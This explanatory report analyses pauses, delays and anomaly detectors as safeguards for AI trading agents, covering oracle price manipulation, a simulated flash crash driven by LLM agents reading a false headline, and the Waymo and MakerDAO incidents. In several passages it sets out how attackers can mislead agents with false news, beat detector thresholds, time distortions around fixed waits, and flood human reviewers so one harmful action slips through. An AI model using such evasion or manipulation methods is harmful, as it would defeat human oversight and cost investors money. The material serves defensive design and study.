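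However, none of these releases contains code for sending orders to a broker. They are research prototypes that produce decisions or simulate trades, so they have no real orders to stop. The danger comes when someone connects one of them to a brokerage account without adding the missing limits.

Conventional trading firms already have to use some controls of this kind. In the United States, brokers with direct access to the market must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The European Union requires algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. A credit limit wouldn't stop most of the trades in Wang and Saxena's experiments, though. A $16,000 order from an account with $20,000 of buying power is within the customer's means, even if the news behind it is false.

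## How long should an agent wait before acting?

A hold needs to be long enough for a false reading to pass, but not so long that the agent loses the benefit of acting on true ones. A simple model illustrates how to balance the two, using invented numbers that are not estimates for any real agent.

### A cost model for waiting

Suppose an agent gets a suspicious reading and can wait w minutes before acting on it. The model needs four quantities:

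- q, the probability that the reading is false;
- L, the loss if the agent acts on a false reading;
- c, the cost of each minute of delay if the reading is true;
- τ (tau), the average time until someone corrects a false reading.

If a correction is equally likely in every minute, a share exp(−w/τ) of false readings remains uncorrected after w minutes. The expected cost is then

C(w) = qL · exp(−w/τ) + (1 − q)cw

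The first term shrinks as the agent waits and the second grows. The total is lowest when one more moment of waiting saves exactly as much as it costs:

(qL/τ) · exp(−w/τ) = (1 − q)c

Solving for w gives the best wait:

w* = τ · ln(qL / ((1 − q)cτ))

If the formula gives a negative value, the best wait is zero. With q = 5%, L = $10,000, c = $20 and τ = 3 minutes, w* is 3 · ln(500/57), or about 6.5 minutes.

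| Wait | Expected loss from false readings | Expected cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| 3 minutes | $184 | $57 | $241 |
| 6.5 minutes | $57 | $124 | $181 |
| 15 minutes | $3 | $285 | $288 |
| 30 minutes | under $1 | $570 | $570 |

Waiting half an hour is worse than not waiting. The first minute of waiting saves $142 and costs $19, while the eighth also costs $19 but saves only $14.

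The owner doesn't need to know L precisely, because the formula contains its logarithm. Doubling the loss to $20,000 adds only about two minutes to the wait.

### When is it right to act at once?

The best wait is zero when qL is at most (1 − q)cτ. In the example, this happens if the possible loss is below $1,140 or the probability that the reading is false is below 0.6%.

The best wait is also zero if corrections are very slow. As τ increases from three minutes, the best wait rises to 9.7 minutes, then falls, and is zero when τ is above 26 minutes because too few corrections arrive each minute to justify the delay. In the Wikipedia study by Carlini and colleagues, about 35% of reversals took longer than 30 minutes, which corresponds to a τ of about 29 minutes. An agent with the costs in this example would therefore gain nothing by waiting for an editor to fix the page. Acting on the page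 immediately could still be unsafe. The agent could instead check another source or drop the action, but the model includes neither option.

Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful. People probably correct obvious errors first, so the falsehoods left after the first few minutes are the ones nobody notices, and further waiting helps less than the formula predicts. The cost per minute of delay also isn't constant for a trading agent. If most of the advantage from a news item disappears within a minute or two, waiting five minutes costs almost as much as waiting an hour. Such an agent should either act at once or wait until it has good evidence.

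### What if the attacker keeps the distortion going?

The term exp(−w/τ) describes errors that other people correct at their own pace, but an attacker who learns that an agent waits 6.5 minutes can try to maintain the false reading for seven. Waiting then helps only if it makes the attack more expensive or more likely to fail. If an attack would earn $100,000 and each minute of distortion costs the attacker $1,000, the agent would have to wait more than 100 minutes for the cost alone to make the attack unprofitable.

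For prices in a trading pool, this cost can be calculated. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, give the loss from multiplying the price by m in a pool that holds y dollars:

loss = y(√m + 1/√m − 2)

In the earlier example of a pool with $2,000,000 and 1,000 ether, quadrupling the price costs $1,000,000 and raising it by 20% costs about $16,600. The formula applies only if the attacker can't sell the ether back to the pool at the inflated price. An attacker with a flash loan can do this, so the attack costs only the trading fees.

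The first few seconds of waiting are especially valuable. If a lender requires the price to last until the next block, other traders have a chance to sell at the inflated price before the lender accepts it. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) recommends a minimum delay for this reason.

Müller and colleagues propose that maintaining a distortion for a given time should cost far more than the most an attacker could gain from it. They leave the exact cost over many blocks to future work. A rough estimate for keeping the price 20% too high is about $83,000 a minute, assuming that other traders restore the price after every 12-second block and the attacker takes the full loss again each time.

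Many other distortions cost almost nothing to maintain. A false web page stays up for free, and warming a thermometer for an hour costs little more than warming it for a minute. Against these attacks, a longer wait helps only by giving people more time to notice the distortion.

### Fixed and random waits

An attacker may not need to maintain the distortion for the whole wait. Suppose an agent always rereads a suspicious price after exactly ten minutes. The attacker can falsify the price for a few seconds at the start and again for ten seconds around the second reading. The two spikes on Qantas Flight 72 got past the 1.2-second filter in the same way, though by accident.

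Suppose the software picks a random moment between five and fifteen minutes after the first reading. A ten-second distortion has a 1 in 60 chance of covering that moment. To be sure of covering it, the attacker has to falsify the price for the full ten minutes.

Randomizing the wait adds little cost if the average stays the same. In the cost model, a random wait between three and ten minutes raises the expected cost by about $14 compared with a fixed wait of 6.5 minutes, because the shorter waits let through more falsehoods than the longer ones stop. The software has to keep the chosen moment secret, and it should set a minimum wait. It should also alert a person after a failed check, because otherwise an attacker could try a ten-second distortion sixty times and have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

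Polymarket's short-term bets on bitcoin show how traders can exploit a price feed when they know exactly when it will be read. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied a contract that pays $1 if bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute period than at its start. The contract originally used the price at a single moment. After it launched in February 2026, the gap between purchases and sales on Binance rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. The paper classified the tenth of periods with the most unusual late orders as manipulated. When those orders went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods.

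Over about two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, while ordinary customers lost $7.6 million. This evidence is indirect, since the accounts were selected by their profits and the traders' intentions couldn't be observed. In the closest contests, only about a quarter of the price move reversed within ten seconds, so some of the late trading may have been genuine. But the surge was largest when a small push could decide the bet, which is hard to explain without manipulation.

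In August 2026 Polymarket began using the average price over the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds now moves the result only a sixth as much. Most of the surge in orders disappeared. The 921 accounts studied made $7.4 million in manipulated periods during the 79 days before the change, and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. This comparison exaggerates the drop because the accounts were chosen for their past winnings, and some had probably just been lucky. Dai and colleagues looked for traders who spread their orders across the whole minute and found no sign of them.

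### Averaging the price over time

A time-weighted average price weights each price by how long it lasted. If price pᵢ lasted for time tᵢ, the average is

(p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + … + pₙtₙ) / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

A 30-minute window on Ethereum contains 150 blocks of 12 seconds. Suppose ether costs $2,000 in 149 of them and $8,000 in one, the price after the large purchase in the example pool. The average is

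(149 × 2,000 + 8,000) / 150 = $2,040

So a price four times too high for one block moves the average by only 2%.

The average reacts just as slowly to real price changes. If ether falls by 20%, to $1,600, the average is still $1,800 after 15 minutes. If ether falls by 40%, to $1,200, the average after 15 minutes is $1,600. A lender that lends up to 75% of the average would then lend $1,200 against collateral worth $1,200, leaving no safety margin. A borrower could profit from a further fall without manipulating anything.

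Even in ordinary price feeds, readings become less accurate as they age. *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) compares 164,002 readings from the Pyth oracle with prices on the exchange OKX at the same moments. Older readings tended to be further from the exchange price, with a correlation of about 0.28.

The window can also be too short. *ACon²* (2022) blames a short window for the losses of Inverse Finance, a lending program whose price an attacker manipulated. OWASP's *SCWE-113*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends longer windows, several observations and a comparison with outside feeds.

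### How much does it cost to move an average?

*Oracles in Decentralized Finance* (Aspembitova and Bentley, 2022) states that the cost of manipulating an average grows in proportion to the length of the window. In the example pool, doubling the window doubles the cost of an attack sustained over every block, but raises the cost of a one-block attack by only about 60%. To raise the 30-minute average by 20% in a single block, an attacker would have to push ether to $62,000 and lose about $7.5 million. Keeping ether at $2,400 for all 150 blocks would raise the average by the same amount and cost only about $2.5 million, if the attacker pays the loss again in each block.

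The slow attack is cheaper here, and it is also harder to notice. A trigger that reacts to a 30% jump would miss it.

Many oracles use a geometric mean, which multiplies the n prices and takes the nth root, and this makes short attacks much harder. Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister (2022) calculated in *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake* that raising a 30-minute geometric average by 20% with one distorted block would require a price more than 700 billion times the true one. For a large pool of ether and dollars, an attacker would need about $710 billion to distort one block enough, but only $978 million if they could distort two.

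These figures are the money an attacker would need to have available, not the amount they would lose. They also depend heavily on the deposits in the pool. Adams and colleagues found that adding about $1.2 million in deposits, spread over a very wide price range, would raise the requirement for one distorted block by around $360 billion.

The main danger Adams and colleagues describe comes from validators, who add new blocks to Ethereum. A validator who controls several blocks in a row can stop other traders from correcting the price between those blocks. Validators know their order at least six minutes ahead, so they can plan for this. The paper estimated that a validator with 1% of the total stake would get three blocks in a row about once every five months. Limiting how far each new price can move the average would help. With a limit of about 2.5 times per block, an attacker would need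 to control at least 30 blocks to shift the average by 20%.

A median over the window protects better against short attacks because an attacker has to falsify about half the blocks. The risk consultancy Chaos Labs compared the two methods for LOOKS, a less traded token. The table shows the capital needed to raise its 30-minute price by 30%.

| Blocks controlled, out of 144 | Geometric average | Median |
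|---|---|---|
| 10 | $7.67 million | Impossible |
| 73 | $4.17 million | $0.95 million |
| 100 | $1.88 million | $0.95 million |
| 144 | $0.95 million | $0.95 million |

The median is cheaper to manipulate once an attacker controls just over half the blocks. Chaos Labs considers that level of control very unlikely on Ethereum. But Aspembitova and Bentley note that a false price can go uncorrected for longer in a pool where people rarely trade, and an attacker may not need to control any blocks there. The median also reflects true changes later. After a sudden 20% fall, it shows no change for the first 15 minutes and then the whole fall at once.

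### Stopping when there is enough evidence

A fixed wait is wasteful if good evidence arrives early. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that decides after each new piece of evidence whether to continue. For an agent, it would work like this:

1. After each answer from a source, calculate how likely that answer is if the reading is true, divided by how likely it is if the reading is false.
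2. Multiply the ratios from all the answers so far.
3. Act if the product reaches an upper limit, drop the action if it reaches a lower limit, and otherwise ask another source.

The limits depend on the error rates the owner will accept. If α is the accepted chance of believing a false reading and β the accepted chance of rejecting a true one, the upper limit is about (1 − β)/α and the lower limit about β/(1 − α). With α and β both at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. If each source confirms 80% of true readings and 20% of false ones, each confirmation multiplies the product by four and each denial divides it by four, so the agent acts once it has three more confirmations than denials.

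The cost model fits the same scheme, with the absence of a correction as the only evidence. The odds that the reading is true start at 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and rise with each minute that passes without a correction, reaching about 167 to 1 after 6.5 minutes. The probability that the reading is false is then 0.6%. Below that level, under the model, the agent should act at once. A single confirmation of the kind just described raises the odds as much as 4.2 minutes without a correction, so it would shorten the wait to about 2.4 minutes.

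The sources have to be independent, or three copies of one false post would push the product to the upper limit.

### Detecting when a feed has changed

Wald's test is used to decide whether one reading is true. A monitoring program instead has to detect when a normally correct feed becomes false, which could happen at any time. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) surveys methods for detecting such a change quickly without too many false alarms.

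The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It gives each reading xₙ a score sₙ, the logarithm of how likely the reading is if the feed has changed divided by how likely it is if the feed hasn't. The running total, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) defines it, can be written as

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + sₙ)

The program raises an alarm when the total, Wₙ, reaches a threshold h. The total can't fall below zero, so a long period of normal readings doesn't delay a later alarm.

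A thermometer's readings might normally vary around the expected temperature with a standard deviation of one degree. A test for an attacker who warms the thermometer by one degree scores each reading as its deviation minus 0.5. If five successive deviations are 0.3, −0.8, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.7, the running total, which cannot fall below 0, is 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and then 2.5.

A higher threshold h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection of a real attack. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average time to a false alarm is at least exp(h) readings. Once the attack starts, the total in this example rises by 0.5 per reading on average, so detection takes about 2h readings.

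| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Approximate detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | At least 1,000 readings | 14 readings |
| 13.8 | At least 1,000,000 readings | 28 readings |

With one reading a minute, doubling the delay from 14 to 28 minutes extends the guaranteed average time to a false alarm from 17 hours to almost two years. In general, if γ is the required average time to a false alarm and D the average rise per reading after the change,

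detection delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

The delay grows only logarithmically with γ and with the number of feeds. For a version of CUSUM that watches E links of an optical network at once, *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025) sets the threshold at ln((E + 1)γ). For 100 thermometers, this formula would raise the threshold from 6.9 to 11.5 and the delay from about 14 to 23 readings.

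Every rule trades delay against false alarms. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) notes that without a limit on false alarms, the fastest rule is to raise an alarm at the first reading. The mathematician Gary Lorden therefore compared rules with the same average time to a false alarm and judged each by its worst-case average delay. He showed that CUSUM's delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are very rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes this result as the first proof of optimality for the problem.

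CUSUM is better at detecting small, lasting changes than small, brief ones. Six readings that are one degree too high raise the total by only about 3, so the attack would probably end before the alarm went off. A five-degree jump like the one in Paris would add about 4.5 per reading and cross the lower threshold at the second reading.

An attacker who knows the rule can also stay just below the threshold. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes attacks that cause no alarms, and others that cause them exactly as often as normal operation does. The detector still limits how large these attackers' distortions can be. Defenders can make such attacks harder by changing the threshold at random from time to time, as *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes. The reason is much the same as for choosing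 a random wait. Defenders can also lower the threshold when an attack would do the most damage. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) models this as a game between attacker and defender and finds that it gives a better balance than a fixed threshold.

### Comparing defences at the same false alarm rate

Any defence can reduce the attack success rate to zero by stopping every action, so that rate should be reported with the false alarm rate, the share of true reports the defence stops. Suppose one check lets 10% of attacks succeed and stops 20% of true reports, while another lets 30% succeed and stops 2%. The first may stop more attacks only because it is set more strictly. To compare them fairly, researchers should adjust both until they stop the same share of true reports, perhaps 2%, then compare how many attacks succeed.

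Wang and Saxena recommend this method for trading agents. They want researchers to vary the threshold and publish the whole curve of attack success against false alarms. For comparison, they give the undefended agent, with 61.7% attack success and no false alarms, and the star pipeline, with 9.5% and almost none. They would call a text filter a clear improvement on the star pipeline if it halved attack success with at most 5% false alarms. That makes sense only if the filter halves the star pipeline's 9.5%, since halving the undefended agent's 61.7% would leave about 31%.

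The choice of true reports matters as much as the rate. Wang and Saxena's protocol uses ordinary news, which is an easy test. True reports of arrests, resignations and sudden price falls would be a harder test because they most resemble the attacks.

If attacks are rare, even a check with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If ten of 1,000 reports are false, a check that catches nine of them and stops 5% of the true ones will stop about 50 true reports, so more than four in five of its alarms will be false.

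When a check makes the agent wait, researchers also need to report the length of the delay. A rule that holds every order for ten seconds and one that holds every order for an hour both have a false alarm rate of 100%, because both delay every true signal. At the cost model's rate of $20 a minute, the first rule costs about $3 per true signal and the second costs $1,200.

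## What do pauses prevent, and what do they cost?

When many agents read the same feed, each agent's order changes the price the others get, so the effect of a pause depends on how many agents use it. Wang and Saxena built a simulated market for FARSIGHT to measure this.

### The simulated market

The market trades a single share for one hour, in steps of one second. The share is always worth $100, so any lower price is a mistake. Each second, the price changes by

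price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

The price impact, λ, starts at $0.0004 per share. It can rise fivefold if the price has been volatile over the past minute, because real markets also absorb orders less easily at such times. Value traders buy below $100 and sell above it, trading 80 shares per second for each dollar the price is away from $100.

If somebody sells s shares per second for long enough, the price settles about s/80 dollars below $100, because at that price the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 per second, should lower the price by about $2.50, or 2.5%. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%.

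Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, the time TradingAgents needs for a decision. The agents don't all decide at the same moment. They buy, sell or hold as often as GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash did in the single-decision tests, and an agent that sells puts its whole position in one order.

One of three shocks begins at minute ten:

- A false headline about an SEC investigation reaches each agent with a probability of 14/15, the share of the reviewed designs that read news. Without agents, the price falls by only 0.1%.
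- A large investor sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes.
- A larger investor sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. This alone lowers the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within the hour.

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. They ran each setting 50 times. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused one in every run, whichever model the agents followed.

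Three hundred agents own 90,000 shares, fewer than the 120,000 that the market absorbed with a 2.6% fall. But they sell within four minutes, at about 350 shares per second, which lowers the price by 4.4% according to the formula. The rest of the fall comes from the rising price impact and from orders that arrive 300 shares at a time. When Wang and Saxena kept the price impact constant, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 still always did. The same happened when they split each sale into four orders.

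In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes while the agents decided what to do. It then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. On average, the owners of 400 agents lost 5.2% compared with holding their shares. An attacker who had bet on a fall before posting the headline would have profited without compromising any agents.

### What each control prevented

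Wang and Saxena tested three controls. The automatic halt they recommend is triggered by a fall of more than three standard deviations within a minute and lasts ten minutes in these tests. Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

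| Controls | False headline | 120,000 shares sold | 220,000 shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration works best against the headline because it stops every agent from acting on it. It has no effect on the other two shocks, where the agents react to a real fall in the price. The hard limits act late after a headline because the first agents sell before any agent has lost money, and 6% of the headline runs with hard limits still ended in a flash crash. The halt is the only single control that works well against all three shocks.

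The halt also helps if corroboration fails. If half of the 400 agents wrongly treat the headline as confirmed, perhaps because a second outlet copied it, the market crashes in 88% of runs. When the halt and hard limits are also in place, it crashes in none.

### Stop trading or sell?

Investors often limit losses with a stop-loss order, which sells automatically when the price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena replaced their hard limit with a stop-loss at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

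A sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one, so the first automatic sales set off a chain of others. The stop-loss orders also bypass the halt. Even with the halt switched on, the largest shock ended in a collapse in all 150 runs.

A limit that only stops trading adds no sales, so it can't start this chain. In a real market, investors who bought at different prices would reach their limits at different times, which would probably slow the chain down.

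### Why the exchange's pause did not start

US exchanges already have a pause for individual stocks, called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). It keeps trades within a band around a reference price, which is the average price over the previous five minutes (Federal Register, 2014). If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes, according to the official LULD Plan.

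Wang and Saxena added this rule to their market with a 5% band. The headline did not start a pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents sold over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. If a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, its five-minute average ends at $96.80 and the lower edge of the band at $91.96, just below the price. If the same fall took ten seconds, the average would hardly change and the price would hit the edge at about $95.

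The real rule updates its reference less often than the simulated one. According to a study guide from CertFuel, the reference changes only when the average has moved by at least 1% and the current reference has been in use for at least 30 seconds. In the same steady fall, the reference would still be about $98 after three and a half minutes. The price would reach a lower edge of about $93, stay there for more than 15 seconds, and trigger a pause. The result of zero pauses may therefore depend on how Wang and Saxena simplified the rule, though a pause that starts after a 7% fall comes too late to prevent much of the damage.

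The simulated pause started twice per run on average during the largest shock. It reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%, still well above the 9.2% fall without agents.

### The measured cost of the controls

In an hour with no shock, every halt is a false alarm. The table gives the average number per hour with 400 agents.

| Model | Halt at three standard deviations | Halt at five standard deviations |
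|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Each halt lasts ten minutes, and at the stricter setting the Gemini agents can't place orders for about 24 minutes of every calm hour. The agents cause many of these halts themselves. Judging by the market's noise and price impact, a move of three standard deviations is only about 15 to 25 cents, and a couple of sales by agents can move the price that far. The looser setting protects almost as well. With the hard limits, it keeps the fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

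The halts and hard limits together cut the Gemini agents' trading from 9.8% to 4.1% of their holdings per hour. But each agent already held 300 shares, so the 300-share cap blocked every further purchase. With a cap of 600 shares, trading returned to 9.8%, which suggests that the cap caused most of the drop in trading and the halts mainly delayed trades.

Pauses could also trap investors in a share whose value has really fallen. To test this, Wang and Saxena lowered the true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners were 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

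This result compares the agents' owners with people who did nothing. An investor who sold in the first seconds after true news would have done better than either, and a halt can prevent that sale. The controls protect the group partly by stopping its members from racing each other to sell. The test also leaves out the losses from corroboration, where an agent has to wait for a second source before it acts on true news.

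Making the agents faster does not replace pauses. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, they sold sooner as prices fell and deepened the largest shock to 35.9%.

### How far can the model be trusted?

The simulated market has only one share, so investors can't move their money into another and a crash can't spread. Its value traders always know that the share is worth $100, and they never run out of money. Real buyers would see the false headline too, and many would wait for a denial before buying, which could make the fall deeper. But real markets also have professional traders who react within milliseconds and might buy before the price had fallen by 5%.

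The agents' decisions come from tests on Microsoft, JPMorgan and Exxon Mobil, but the simulated market is about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share. Wang and Saxena therefore also tried deeper markets. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents always caused a crash. That is about 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and decide as the same model does.

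The number of agents needed to crash the market also depends on when they decide. When each agent had its own decision interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. The finding that 300 agents are enough therefore applies only to agents that all decide within the same four minutes.

Each model's behaviour in a given market state comes from only nine answers. Wang and Saxena tested the effect of this small sample by redrawing the nine answers at random 30 times. With 800 Gemini agents, the sale of 120,000 shares caused a flash crash in 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the redraw, so that result is weak evidence about Gemini. The result for the news headline is much firmer, because DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they read the headline. In a further test, Luna made live decisions for each agent instead of following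 the recorded frequencies, and the market crashed just as often.

The comparison between controls is more reliable than any single percentage. Wang and Saxena varied the market and the agents in 15 ways, and in every case the halt and hard limits kept the fall within 1.1 percentage points of what it was without agents.

### San Francisco, December 2025

In the simulation, an agent that stops is harmless. A driverless taxi that stops at a junction is in everyone's way.

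On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car could also ask a remote employee to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these confirmations out of caution in its early days. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that some waited a long time for an answer.

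Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. It reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic rather than dark lights. In a summary, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts more than 1,500 stalled taxis, apparently confusing stops with cars. It also reports at least 63 cases in which somebody had to remove a car by hand.

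*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked fire crews on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

The backlog of requests can't explain everything. A Waymo car was already in the way at the substation at about 2:20 p.m., long before the 5 p.m. surge. The city received most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the suspension did not clear the stalled cars. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have been unable to reach anyone. Philip Koopman, an expert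 on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

A small increase in requests can overload reviewers. Suppose ten reviewers each handle one request a minute from driverless cars. At nine requests a minute, no car waits long. At twelve, the backlog grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the next one waits 12 minutes for an answer. In March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* This can work if cars need help at different times, but in a power cut they all need it at once.

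Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some of the stalled taxis were also blocking others, so operators might have had to free them in a certain order. That is hard if each request reaches an operator as a separate case.

The lights really were dark, nobody had falsified anything, and the cars had mostly read the lights correctly. The harm came from the cars' default of staying put until somebody answered.

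### MakerDAO, March 2020

The crypto crash of 12 March 2020 tested MakerDAO's delayed prices, which take effect an hour after the program records them. Ether lost over half its value in about 36 hours, and MakerDAO began auctioning the collateral of about 1,200 loans. In many auctions, bots won the ether with bids of almost nothing. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* puts the value of that ether at more than $8 million. The program ended up short by about 5.4 million Dai, its own currency, which is designed to be worth a dollar.

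A wrong or late price, which some early reports blamed, can only start an auction. It doesn't explain why nobody offered more than zero for ether worth over $100 a coin. The Defiant's *Ether Plunge Tests DeFi Giant While Ripple Effects Have Just Begun* (2020) mentioned both faulty oracles and a congested network, and ForkLog wrote that the congestion had kept the oracles from updating properly.

MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) gives a better explanation. Only about four operators were running bidding bots. One had technical trouble, one ran out of Dai, and the other two submitted the zero bids. Fees on Ethereum had also jumped, so bids offering the usual fee got stuck in the queue.

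Bidders also had little time. According to an opinion piece reposted by Cryptonewz (2020), MakerDAO had earlier cut the minimum bid duration from three days to ten minutes. The piece counts 1,462 zero-bid sales among 3,994 liquidations, or 37%, whereas MakerDAO counts 4,447 auctions in total. Ten minutes may be long enough to outbid somebody on a normal day, but it is too short when a transaction can take longer than that to go through, so the wait that failed was the one in the auction.

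MakerDAO argues that the one-hour price delay helped borrowers by giving them more time, but the delay also caused trouble for DeFi Saver, a service that automatically repays its customers' debts when their collateral runs low. MakerDAO liquidated loans whose collateral fell below 150% of the debt, and many customers had told DeFi Saver to step in at 170% or 175%. But the next price was going to be $136.75, down from $166. At that price, a loan with 170% collateral would drop straight to 140%, skipping the range in which the automatic repayment worked. If the price had fallen in smaller steps, the software might have been able to act, although the congestion could have stopped it anyway.

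The update put 80 of the service's 280 loans at risk. The service's staff used the time before the price took effect to repay debt by hand, which cut the number at risk to 30.

CoinDesk (2020) adds that, according to some reports, a stuck oracle caused needless liquidations after ether had recovered. If so, an old price harmed some borrowers directly. But the evidence doesn't link the one-hour delay to the zero bids, which caused the largest losses. MakerDAO found too little evidence to say whether the zero bids were a planned attack.

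### How can an attacker exploit the pause?

An attacker who knows about a check can try to set it off, much as the phantom pedestrian set off the Tesla's cautious braking. Market halts can be just as cheap to trigger. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, selling 600 shares lowers the price by 24 cents, which is probably enough to start the halt. The seller gets about $70 less than the shares are worth, and the halt keeps 400 agents from trading for ten minutes. A rival could use that time to buy shares that the agents would have bought, or could trigger another halt just before an important announcement.

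The cost of provoking a halt rises with the square of the price move. To move the price five standard deviations instead of three, the attacker would need about 1,000 shares and lose about $200. That is still cheap, but moving the price of real shares that trade in larger volumes would cost far more.

Flooding the reviewers takes more requests but less precision. An attacker sends many harmless readings that look suspicious, and the backlog grows as it did in San Francisco. If unanswered actions stay blocked, the flood stops the service, but if they go ahead after a deadline, the attacker can hide one harmful action among hundreds of harmless ones. Wang and Saxena point out that somebody who approves a hundred correct drafts a day is unlikely to catch the one an attacker has altered.

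Finally, a pause can leave an agent's old offer open at a price that others know is wrong. Suppose an agent is paused after offering 300 shares for sale at $100 each, and good news then raises the price to $108. If the pause blocks the agent's new orders but leaves the old offer open, anyone can buy the shares at $100, and the agent's owner loses $2,400.

A lender that relies on a delayed price takes a similar risk. MakerDAO's rule allowed a loan of at most $100 for every $150 of collateral, so borrowing and then abandoning the collateral pays only if the collateral has lost more than a third of its recorded value. The update that worried DeFi Saver lowered the price by 18%, well within that margin. With a longer delay during the same crash, the fall might have exceeded a third.

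### Making the pause harder to exploit

Narrowing a pause reduces what an attacker gains by triggering it. If the price of one share looks wrong, the software can stop trading that share and keep trading the others. Wang and Saxena recommend that operators be able to isolate one agent without shutting down the whole system, and that they limit how often an agent can use its tools. Operators could also stop using a source once it has caused a set number of pauses in an hour. But an attacker might then get a legitimate source excluded by making it look suspicious, so a person should review the exclusion.

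Many systems can also take a smaller or safer action while they wait. A car that gets no answer within a minute could pull over where it blocks nobody, if there is room. A trading agent could place a small part of its order. Such actions limit the harm from both false alarms and false readings.

Like the hold, the old value needs an expiry time, which should be shorter for actions that create new risk. A lender could stop granting new loans on a price that is more than an hour old while still letting borrowers repay. A trading agent should cancel its non-essential offers as soon as a halt begins, as Wang and Saxena recommend.

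The people who answer requests are usually the scarcest resource. An operator could reserve two of the ten reviewers in the earlier example for urgent cases, such as a car in front of an ambulance. A flood of ordinary requests could then no longer delay urgent cases, but the ordinary requests would wait longer. If twelve ordinary requests arrived each minute, the backlog after an hour would be 240 instead of 120, and the wait would be 30 minutes instead of 12. The software has to determine urgency from facts it can measure, such as the car's position, because an attacker could label every request urgent. Wang and Saxena's proposal to require two separate signals only for large or urgent orders saves reviewers' time in a similar way.

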